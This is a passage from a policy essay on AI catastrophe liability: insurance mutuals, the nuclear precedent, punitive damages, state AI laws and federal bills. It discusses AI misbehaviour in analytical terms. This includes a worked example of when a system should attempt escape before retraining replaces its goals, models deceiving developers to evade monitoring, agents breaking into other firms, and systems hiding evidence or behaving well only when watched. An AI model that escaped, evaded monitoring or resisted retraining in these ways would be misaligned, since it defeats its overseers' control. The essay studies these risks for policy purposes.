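Trout's longer paper explains how such a mutual might come about. A law would require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would share the parent's optimism. If the developers failed to organise a mutual, the government would force insurers to form a joint pool, which would charge more.

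Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover from a mutual insurer they own together, and one has an accident that uses up its full $2 billion. If the five share the cost equally, each pays $400 million. So each developer has a reason to inspect the others beforehand, and its engineers understand the technology better than any outside insurer does. Trout points out that most cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals.

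A mutual insurer owned by five AI companies would probably share their optimism, and an outside insurer is useful partly because it may not. The members would also compete for the same customers, so each might hide its most alarming results from the others.

Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer for the whole industry would therefore want every member to meet the usual standard, but might resist raising it, because a higher standard could make more members liable. Strict liability would remove that reason to resist.

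### Making rivals pay

Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes that if one frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the others would have to pay the rest. The companies would not be required to set up an insurer. A formula would set each company's share according to its riskiness, using figures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI.

For example, suppose company A is worth $50 billion and causes $200 billion of harm. Companies B, C and D must pay the other $150 billion. If the formula gives them shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they pay $75 billion, $45 billion and $30 billion.

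The victims are much better off, but A still loses at most $50 billion, so it has no more reason of its own to be careful than before. Any improvement in safety has to come from pressure by B, C and D. Friedman expects them to monitor A, form a mutual insurer or share tools for keeping AI under control, since better safety anywhere in the industry would reduce what they might owe.

They would need some power over A, such as a right to inspect its systems, and A would reasonably suspect them of using inspections to learn its secrets or slow it down. The proposed formula is also crude, because a company that switched to a safer design would still owe the same share if its computing power and revenue didn't change. And B might not have $75 billion, so A's accident could bankrupt B even if B had been careful.

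### The nuclear precedent

American law already covers nuclear accidents through a combination of private insurance and payments from other reactor operators. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers didn't offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers responded by pooling their funds. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the operators.

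Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance, which is no more than in 1957 after adjusting for inflation. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, with no more than about $25 million per reactor due in any year. With 95 reactors, that adds nearly $16 billion. The table shows who would pay for three accidents of different sizes.

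| Harm | Site's own insurance | All operators together | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion ($47 million per reactor) | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) | $33.7 billion |

The industry's liability ends at about $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything above that. The limit is low for a bad accident, since Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The operators' shared layer has never been used, even for Three Mile Island, which cost the insurers only about $71 million in claims.

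The insurers' pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it rates as riskier. The payments also gave operators a reason to watch one another. Reddy writes in a newsletter about AI liability that this was part of why they set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

The money would be easy to raise from AI companies, since five developers could match the nuclear operators' $15.8 billion by promising $3.2 billion each. But nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful. A federal regulator licenses every plant, and a meltdown destroys a reactor worth billions of dollars. An AI company can still have its model after an accident, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face. So nuclear power's record is weak evidence that insurance alone would make AI companies careful.

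### The government as insurer

Several proposals would use public money to cover losses beyond what private insurance covers. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act is another model. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed to share future losses with them. The programme covers up to $100 billion a year.

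Trout would make the government directly responsible for the risks that private insurers cannot cover, and fund this with his fee on each training run. He argues that governments are already exposed to these risks, because they cannot credibly promise not to help the victims of a major disaster. Because developers would pay the fee in advance, it could discourage them from taking risks as severe as human extinction.

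A correct fee might stop a project altogether. If the system in Weil's earlier example carried $81 billion of expected harm, a firm worth $50 billion could not afford to train it. Weil thinks insurance premiums could have the same effect, and that a company that cannot afford one *should* slow down or change direction.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research that benefits every developer. Each developer would choose projects to support, and the government would add to its contribution using a method called quadratic financing. If the contributions to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

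total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The formula therefore favours research that several companies find useful. It would also reward four developers for secretly agreeing to support one another's pet projects, so Trout's proposal would need penalties for collusion.

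### Why insurers are wary

Insurers normally base prices on past claims, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. They need only a price at which they are willing to risk their own money, and they can set it high when they have little evidence.

A high premium does not necessarily make a company safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the history of cyber insurance, argue in Lawfare that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce risk. If an insurer can't tell a safe lab from a dangerous one, both labs pay the same premium. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem but replies that insurers can still require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do with two-step logins. He adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size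 would discourage it from expanding too fast.

Insurers find it harder to manage losses that happen at the same time. A meltdown at one reactor doesn't cause meltdowns at others, but thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but was concerned about a fault in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once.

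Pooling the risk among AI companies would not remove this problem, because they train their models in similar ways and might all have the same weakness. Catastrophe bonds could help by bringing in money from outside the insurance industry, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests. Investors buy a bond that pays high interest and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. But they too would have to estimate how likely the disaster is.

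Many insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers did much the same with cyberattacks before a separate market for cyber insurance developed. Trout says existing policies almost certainly already exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. A law that required insurance but allowed such exclusions would make companies buy policies that didn't cover the disasters people fear most.

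### Keeping the developer careful

Insurance can make a company more careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a $100 billion policy and causes a $20 billion accident. If the policy pays from the first dollar, the developer's only loss is a higher premium next year. If the policy pays only after the developer's own assets run out, it pays the whole $20 billion itself.

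According to Trout, Weil prefers the second arrangement because the company keeps its original reason to be careful and the insurer adds another. But the policy would not save the company from bankruptcy, and a start-up that already feared running out of money might care little about the added risk of failure.

Trout doubts that money is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe they are in a race that will decide humanity's future. If he is right, an insurer's power to insist on precautions matters more than the premium.

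### Insuring punitive damages

In several states, including California and New York, insurers are not allowed to pay a company's punitive damages. Courts there reason that the punishment should fall on the wrongdoer. This is a serious obstacle to Hanson's and Weil's proposals, because almost all the money they want companies to pay is punitive. In Weil's clinical trial example, a California insurer could pay only the $10 million in compensation, about half a percent of what the developer would owe, and would have no reason to charge premiums for the rest.

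Other states are more permissive. Delaware's courts allow such cover, and a Virginia statute permits it for injuries and deaths caused by negligence, including wilful negligence, but not for intentional acts. Some large companies buy special policies abroad, often in Bermuda, to avoid the bans. A state that adopted Hanson's or Weil's rule could pass a statute like Virginia's. The usual objection to insuring punishment is weaker here, because both rules are meant to put a price on risk, and a premium that rises with the risk does that.

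For nuclear accidents, however, the Price-Anderson Act bars punitive damages against contractors whom the federal government has agreed to indemnify. Congress might reasonably insist on the same limit before promising public money for AI disasters.

Insurance also covers only the liability that courts actually impose, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in a commentary. If a judge would cut Hanson's $72 billion award to $100 million, an insurer will charge for a risk of $100 million. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a large award collectible only if courts are willing to impose one.

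### When cover would have to begin

A requirement that took effect only when a company released a model would not cover an intelligence explosion that began during internal research. It also would not have covered the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. Bloomberg Law reports that some existing AI insurance policies cover only models the company has declared, and only for their declared purpose.

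Weil's design is better suited to this because a policy would cover everything the developer does, including training. A large new training run, or abilities beyond those the insurer had assessed, would reopen the policy, but ordinary updates would not.

Self-improvement could fail to trigger that exception. Twelve monthly updates that each raised a system's ability by 5% would together raise it by 80%, though each might look too small to reopen the policy. Trout's fee has a similar gap, because a system that became more capable by rewriting the software around it might never need another training run. A policy could instead reopen after a set total gain in ability, or once AI was doing more than a set share of the company's research.

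The insurer would then need continuous access to the company's internal systems and the right to suspend cover at short notice. Suspending cover would stop the work only if the law made it illegal to continue without insurance.

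## Fines, licence loss and criminal penalties without a victim

Congress or a state legislature could ban the training of powerful models, or require developers to have insurance or a licence before training one. It could then punish a company for breaking the rule even if the company's AI had not yet hurt anyone. California already has a law that fines AI developers for breaking safety rules, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. In 2026, members of Congress proposed far harsher penalties, including prison and the forced closure of companies.

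### How a fine differs from damages

| | Damages | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An injury | A broken rule |
| What the other side must prove | That the AI caused the harm, usually fault, and recklessness for punitive damages | That the company broke the rule |
| Who brings the case | The victim | The government |
| Who gets the money | Mostly the victim | Mostly the public treasury |
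| Timing | After an accident, often by years | Any time after the breach |

If an AI system gained access to a nuclear arsenal and its developer shut it down before anyone suffered a loss, the developer would owe nothing under Hanson's formula. A government could seek a fine at once, but only if a law already required the developer to prevent such access. A jury does not need such a law to hold a company liable, so liability can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw.

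Criminal penalties can be imposed on the people who made the decision, whereas shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious crimes, that the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully.

The right to a jury limits how federal agencies can impose fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury, because the fine was a punishment and the charge closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim. An agency that wants to fine someone for that kind of conduct now has to sue in federal court.

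But the Court did not overrule a 1977 decision that let the government fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. Congress had created those duties, and they had no close equivalent in ordinary lawsuits. A rule requiring AI companies to keep a working off switch looks much like a workplace safety rule. A fine for carelessly letting an AI agent damage another company's servers looks more like a negligence claim, so the developer would have a better argument for a jury trial.

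A jury would have an easier job in a penalty case than under Weil's proposal, because no one would have to estimate the chance of human extinction. The jury would decide whether the company broke the rule, and under a 1987 Supreme Court decision the judge could then set the amount of the penalty.

### The state laws and their fines

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report an incident or making a false statement about a risk.

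Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, contrast SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 focused on making companies liable for harm their systems caused.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

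California and New York punish companies for concealing risks or ignoring their own plans, but neither forbids AI self-improvement. California's SB 53 also leaves out some near misses, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

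The fines are tiny relative to the revenue of the companies that matter most. New York's maximum fine of $3 million is less than 20 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, which takes in $81 billion a year. A fine of this size would not persuade a company to buy a $1 billion safeguard.

Small fines could weaken a victim's case for punitive damages, because judges compare the two. Hanson's $72 billion award is 72,000 times California's $1 million maximum fine for one violation, and a developer's lawyers would cite that difference to argue that the award is excessive.

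### The federal proposals

Congress had turned none of these proposals into law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would punish or stop | Harshest consequence | Latest known status | Effect on state tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause on advanced AI | Forced dissolution, 20 years in prison | Unveiled in September | None in the sponsors' summary |
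| Human Control Over AI Act | Self-improvement without federal approval | Criminal penalties | Announced in September, apparently not introduced | May add strict liability |
| FRONTIER Act | Breaking safety and reporting rules, or defying an emergency order | $10 million a day, 10 years in prison | Introduced in July | Keeps generally applicable law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lacking a way to shut down a model, or defying an order | $20 million a day | Introduced in July | None stated |
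| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing directly | None | Announced in September | None reported |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Failing to design against catastrophic risks | Government blocks the release | No text by mid-September | Overrides state AI laws, with the effect on tort unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe | Court blocks the release | Anthropic is lobbying for it | None reported |

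The most severe proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. On 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) described the bill as forthcoming. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported its unveiling on 23 September.

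A company that violated the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and permanently dissolves it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

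Dissolution costs shareholders no more than bankruptcy would, but a court could order it without waiting for a disaster. In the earlier example of a $50 billion firm and a trillion-dollar disaster, liability gave the firm an expected loss of at most $0.5 billion. If starting the project were illegal and the firm thought it had a 50% chance of being caught and dissolved, its expected loss would be $25 billion. However, dissolution would leave less money for anyone the firm had already injured.

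Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would bar models from recursively improving themselves, or changing their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, so it could stop a company's work by refusing a licence. Employees who disabled safeguards or logs would face criminal penalties. Deploying a model that destroyed civilian populations would become a crime against humanity.

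It is doubtful that the bill would impose strict liability. Sina's *美议员提出重磅法案* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, lists a strict liability standard among the bill's provisions. Stan's account of the same report and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* do not mention one. Semafor reported that an earlier five-step plan of Khanna's called for liability and criminal penalties for companies, but that liability could be for negligence. Stan had not seen the bill's text in late September, and Khanna appears not to have introduced it since.

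### Orders to stop

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create national rules much like those of the states. Each violation could cost $1 million for every day it lasted. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe.

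The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause the harm in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A first order could last 45 days, followed by a renewable final order of 90 days.

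For a successful company, the suspension would be much more expensive than the fine for ignoring it. Anthropic takes in about $222 million a day, so an order that stopped all its sales for 45 days would cost it about $10 billion in revenue. Defying the order would cost at most $450 million in fines for a single continuing violation, at $10 million a day. The loss from obeying would be smaller if the order covered only one model, and stopping would save some computing costs. Even so, the fine might not be enough to deter a company, which is a good reason for the bill's other penalties. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, and a court would have to order the company to comply.

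The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has larger fines but no prison terms. Developers would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident. After a hearing, the department could itself impose fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations involving an order. Companies would probably challenge those fines under *Jarkesy*. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of that problem because the government would have to collect its fines in court.

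Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have applied there. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models at the time. The department could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents are on another company's servers. But the bill also covers only technology that a company makes available to others, which would seem to exclude OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

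When setting a fine, the department would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation. This would give companies a reason to report their own near misses, whereas in a lawsuit such disclosure mainly helps the plaintiffs.

Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model's release. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect the evaluator's independence. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but waiting for a ruling could be dangerous if a system was improving quickly. Halting a release would also not stop a system from improving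 itself inside the company.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. LaCasse (2026), citing Semafor's sources, writes that much of their motivation came from the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that self-improving AI could cause human extinction. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in court.

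The Stop Rogue AI Act is much milder. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for AI agents within a year, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, which accident victims need as evidence.

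An older Senate bill sets a minimum fine instead of a maximum. Under Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer that refused to take part in federal testing would pay at least $1 million a day. Judges could therefore impose a much larger fine on a company that could easily afford $1 million a day.

Any binding law looked unlikely in the autumn. Common Dreams reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, hoped any safeguards would be voluntary. President Trump said AI companies would police one another because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. His argument relies on incentives, as the case for liability does, and has the same weakness, because a company can lose no more than its own value.

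### One company under each definition

Suppose AI agents write 80% of the code that trains a company's next model, while engineers choose the experiments, read some of the code and start every training run. By late 2026 this was an ordinary way for a leading lab to work. Whether the company would break the law depends on definitions that vary widely.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways, neither of which depends on who wrote the training code. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the U.S. government.

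The first definition is broad because a system only has to match humans on many tasks, whereas Good's machine would far surpass them at everything. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet this definition. The company could respond that when Epoch AI tested models on work done by Epoch's own staff, every model failed. A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a court might well find that this definition fails to do so.

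Khanna's definition is narrower. He told NBC that self-improving AI is "AI that can train itself" without needing humans, and that nobody could build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* (2026). The company would not violate a ban that used this definition, because its engineers still choose the experiments and start the runs. It would probably still comply if agents wrote all the code and one engineer approved each run without reading anything. Such a ban might never apply to the gradual handover of research that people worry about.

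The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act don't define self-improvement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to assess and report catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI, but it could let its agents write as much code as it liked until the risk became imminent. Under the Kill Switch Act, the work wouldn't count as loss of control because the company authorised it. If an agent changed its own safety restrictions without permission, that would count, as long as it happened outside a test.

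One clause in the FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order against a model to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal representations. But if the suspended model had written the next model's training code, the company could argue that the clause covers only training data. The Secretary would then have to name the new model in the order.

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed a definition that fits the company much better. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal evaluators track how much AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. The evaluators could ask a developer how much of that work it completed without human review. A company that accepted 80% of its code without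 anyone reading it would have to report an alarming figure, but the sponsors' summary includes no penalty.

A legislature could combine that measure with a fine, for instance by requiring a licence once AI does more than half of a company's research without review. It would then have to define review, since an engineer could approve 500 changes in an afternoon without checking them properly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a proposed federal framework partly because there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Under the framework, a government centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating.

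Hanson's formula has the same problem with definitions, but a mistake would have smaller consequences. With F at 3, a court that wrongly decided the company's system was improving itself would triple the damages for an accident that had hurt someone. Under a ban, the same mistake could close the company and send its engineers to prison even if no accident had happened.

### What would happen to state laws and lawsuits

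The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill is meant to displace. Supporters of the bill prefer uniform national standards to different rules in each state, as the Office of Rep. Obernolte explained when announcing it.

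Ordinary tort law would survive, because the bill lets states keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence and ask for punitive damages. A state law that applied Hanson's formula only to AI companies would not qualify for that exception, but it would probably survive because paying for harm is not one of the three areas the bill preempts. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is more likely to be preempted, because a developer could argue that its record-keeping requirement is a state disclosure rule.

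The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June, included a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer might have argued that this override blocked the ARCH Act, which declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. The Senate negotiators also want to override state AI laws, and the effect on victims would depend on whether tort claims count as AI laws under the final text.

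The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a federal override could remove state law before the federal system could function. The FRONTIER Act would create such a gap, because it would give developers a year after enactment to publish their safety plans but would not similarly delay the override. During that gap, tort law would be one of the few remaining legal pressures on developers.

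### Bans or payments

Supporters of a ban think the danger is too great to put a price on. Sanders's office points out that leading AI companies have said they would stop if their systems became hard to operate safely, but argues that they are racing ahead anyway. Khanna thinks governments should act before anyone can build a system that trains itself. Their comparison with nuclear weapons is apt if the risk is high, since nobody suggests letting companies build warheads on the condition that they pay for any damage.

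Even Weil would want a regulator able to stop a system with a 5% chance of causing extinction. A ban also does not rely on near misses, which might be rare if systems are deceptive. Breaking it can carry a prison sentence, which may deter people who care little about money. If Trout is right about what drives Altman and Musk, the prospect of 20 years in prison is more likely to change their behaviour than a higher insurance premium.

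People who prefer payments to bans doubt that governments know enough to choose what to prohibit. McCluskey trusts whoever must pay for an accident to judge the risk better than politicians would. Hanson's test is whether a policy would do little harm if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. A permanent ban on superintelligence fails that test because it would give up any benefits such systems might provide.

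Johnson made a related argument against regulation, saying that Congress was less qualified than AI companies to understand the technology. This is a better argument for liability than against regulation, because a company that has to pay for accidents can choose its own precautions without Congress needing to know which ones are best.

A ban would also not help the victims of an accident that happened despite it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for strict liability partly because victims cannot see the design and safety choices that developers make in private. It does not treat liability as a substitute for control, and a member of its staff endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act. Bans and liability are compatible, since a government could prohibit the few projects whose risks no company could pay for and rely on liability for the rest.

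If only the United States banned self-improvement, or only American courts imposed huge damages, the work could move abroad. Sanders and Casar would make an international ban the aim of American policy, and Khanna wants a treaty with China that each side could verify. An inspector might find it easier to check that a company has stopped a large training run than that a foreign court would award the right damages. Checking that the company's engineers still read their agents' code would be much harder.

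Khanna's plan combines a ban with a requirement that companies buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. But if the agency approved self-improvement for research inside a company, that work could go ahead without the insurance.

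## What the threat of liability would and would not prevent

Under a ban, a company has to stop. Liability works only if the people running a project change their plans because they expect to pay for an accident. For Hanson's or Weil's damages to have that effect, all of the following have to be true:

- near misses happen before any catastrophe
- somebody notices them and traces them to the company
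- the company expects to pay a large sum for them
- its managers believe their system could cause one
- the threat of payment bites before the company builds its next generation of models.

Each is more likely if an intelligence explosion is slow. In the examples below, a slow explosion takes five years to go from failed escape attempts by AI systems to systems that nobody can stop, and a fast one takes three months.

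### Warnings, lawsuits and the speed of AI

Suppose the industry has a near miss every six months on average during this dangerous period. A slow explosion would produce about ten near misses, while a fast one would have a 39% chance of producing at least one. The rate might be higher in a fast explosion, because companies would be running more copies of each system, or lower, because the systems would be better at hiding.

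Weil's punitive damages could deter developers even if no near misses occurred, as long as each developer expected to have one before a catastrophe. Filan replies in the AXRP interview that ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims won't sue and juries vary. If ten near misses were split evenly among five developers, each would have only two.

For a company to be held liable, someone must also trace the accident to it. Hugging Face and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not make that connection on their own. Investigators would have years to compare logs in a slow intelligence explosion, but in a fast one the agents might learn to hide evidence faster than anyone could learn to find it.

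The effects of these gaps multiply. In an earlier example, a firm worth $50 billion had a 50% chance of a near miss that would cost it $20 billion in damages. Its expected payment was $10 billion, so it was willing to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that halved the risk. Now assume that outsiders trace only half of near misses to the firm, that only half of those lead to a successful lawsuit, and that the managers think a near miss is half as likely as it really is. The managers' estimate of the expected payment falls to $1.25 billion. By that estimate, the safeguard would save the firm about $0.6 billion, which is less than its $1 billion price, so they don't buy it.

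A court could make up for the untraced accidents and failed lawsuits by quadrupling the award to $80 billion, as Polinsky and Shavell's rule implies. But the firm doesn't have that much money, and the court would still have to guess how badly the managers had underestimated the risk.

Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, writes that liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to guard against extreme risks, because the potential costs are so large that managers tend to put them out of mind. Making companies pay for near misses might help a little, since managers can imagine a $20 billion bill more easily than the end of the world. Weil accepts that liability would have less effect on a company whose leaders dismiss the danger, and relies on insurers to be more cautious. He also accepts that a developer could release a dangerous system that everyone had good reason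 to think was safe, and he doubts that any policy short of a ban could prevent that.

Lawsuits are slow even compared with a slow intelligence explosion. Exxon's oil spill happened in March 1989, the jury reached its $5 billion verdict in September 1994, and by March 1999 Exxon had paid none of the punitive damages, according to Multinational Monitor (1999). The Supreme Court did not settle the amount until 2008. An AI company that released a new generation of models every six months would release 11 generations in the five and a half years that passed between the spill and the jury's verdict.

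Some cases end much sooner. A mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and Ramakrishnan notes that the company and Google agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026. Her case had lasted a little over a year, which is still several times longer than a fast intelligence explosion would take.

The threat of a verdict can deter a company long before a court reaches one, so liability can still be useful when courts are slow. But delay weakens the threat. If a company discounts future payments by 10% a year, a $20 billion bill due in five and a half years is equivalent to about $11.8 billion today. A fast-growing company that expects its investments to return 25% a year would treat the same bill as about $5.9 billion.

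Managers who expect a fast explosion have even less reason to worry about damages. They may think that by the time damages are due, their company will be so rich that $20 billion is trivial, or that no courts will be left to collect it. Managers who don't expect an explosion may think their company will never owe damages. Liability is therefore likely to have the most influence on people who think an explosion is possible but will take years.

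### Disasters without a warning

Some catastrophes might happen without any near misses first. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, that the punitive damages he proposes would not work for those risks. A developer that expected no small accidents would not fear punitive damages, and it would be unable to pay after the catastrophe.

Weil argues in the AXRP interview that an AI system that wanted to escape may not wait until it was sure to succeed, because its developer might retrain it and change its goals first. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of escaping today and would have an 80% chance in a year, but there is a 95% chance that retraining will have replaced its goals by then. Waiting gives it only a 4% chance of escaping with its present goals, so it should try now. Nine in ten such attempts would fail, and some of those failures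 would be near misses.

This argument holds only if the intelligence explosion is slow. If the system needed to wait only a month to reach the same 80%, and had a 50% chance of being retrained in that month, waiting would give it a 40% chance, so a system that could reason this way would stay quiet.

Weil also points out that even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might. A developer doesn't know in advance which kind it is building, so it still has some reason to be careful. This argument holds as long as developers can't tell the two kinds apart. If tests showed that a model reliably behaved well whenever it might be caught, the developer could expect few lawsuits from what might be the most dangerous model.

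### Fixing only what shows

A company that fears damages for near misses might get rid of the near misses and leave the underlying danger, which Weil says worries him. His formula partly deals with this problem, because the award for each remaining near miss rises as their number falls, but it works only if at least one accident reaches a court.

Accidents that hurt nobody outside the company are the easiest to keep out of court. Suppose a developer's agents keep trying to break into other firms' computers. The developer could find out why and retrain them, or it could install a filter that blocks the connections. The filter is cheaper, ends the lawsuits, and makes the world somewhat safer, at least until an agent finds a way around it. But the agents would still be inclined to attempt break-ins, without anyone outside the company knowing.

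The most important accidents with a self-improving system may happen on the developer's own computers, which hold its training code and model weights. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had stopped at OpenAI's own systems, no outsider would have suffered a loss, so nobody could have sued. The damages Hanson and Weil propose would therefore give companies much more reason to prevent break-ins at other firms than to prevent takeovers of their own servers.

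### The cost of knowing

Companies can also reduce their liability by not looking for danger. Bad findings hurt sales, which already discourages companies from studying the risks of their products. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits make this worse. A record of careful testing may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but it can also help victims prove that the product injured them and that the company knew it might, which could lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same incentive.

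Liability gives AI companies a reason not to find out whether their systems might evade human control. He thinks this problem is more serious for AI because almost all the expertise is inside the companies, so society depends on them to investigate.

Testing still makes financial sense if the company can cheaply fix whatever it finds. A carmaker that discovers a faulty bolt can replace it before anyone gets hurt, but an AI developer that discovers its model is deceptive may not know how to fix it. If it doesn't, it has to choose between giving up the model and releasing it despite having a written record of the danger. A company that expects to face that choice has a financial reason not to run the test.

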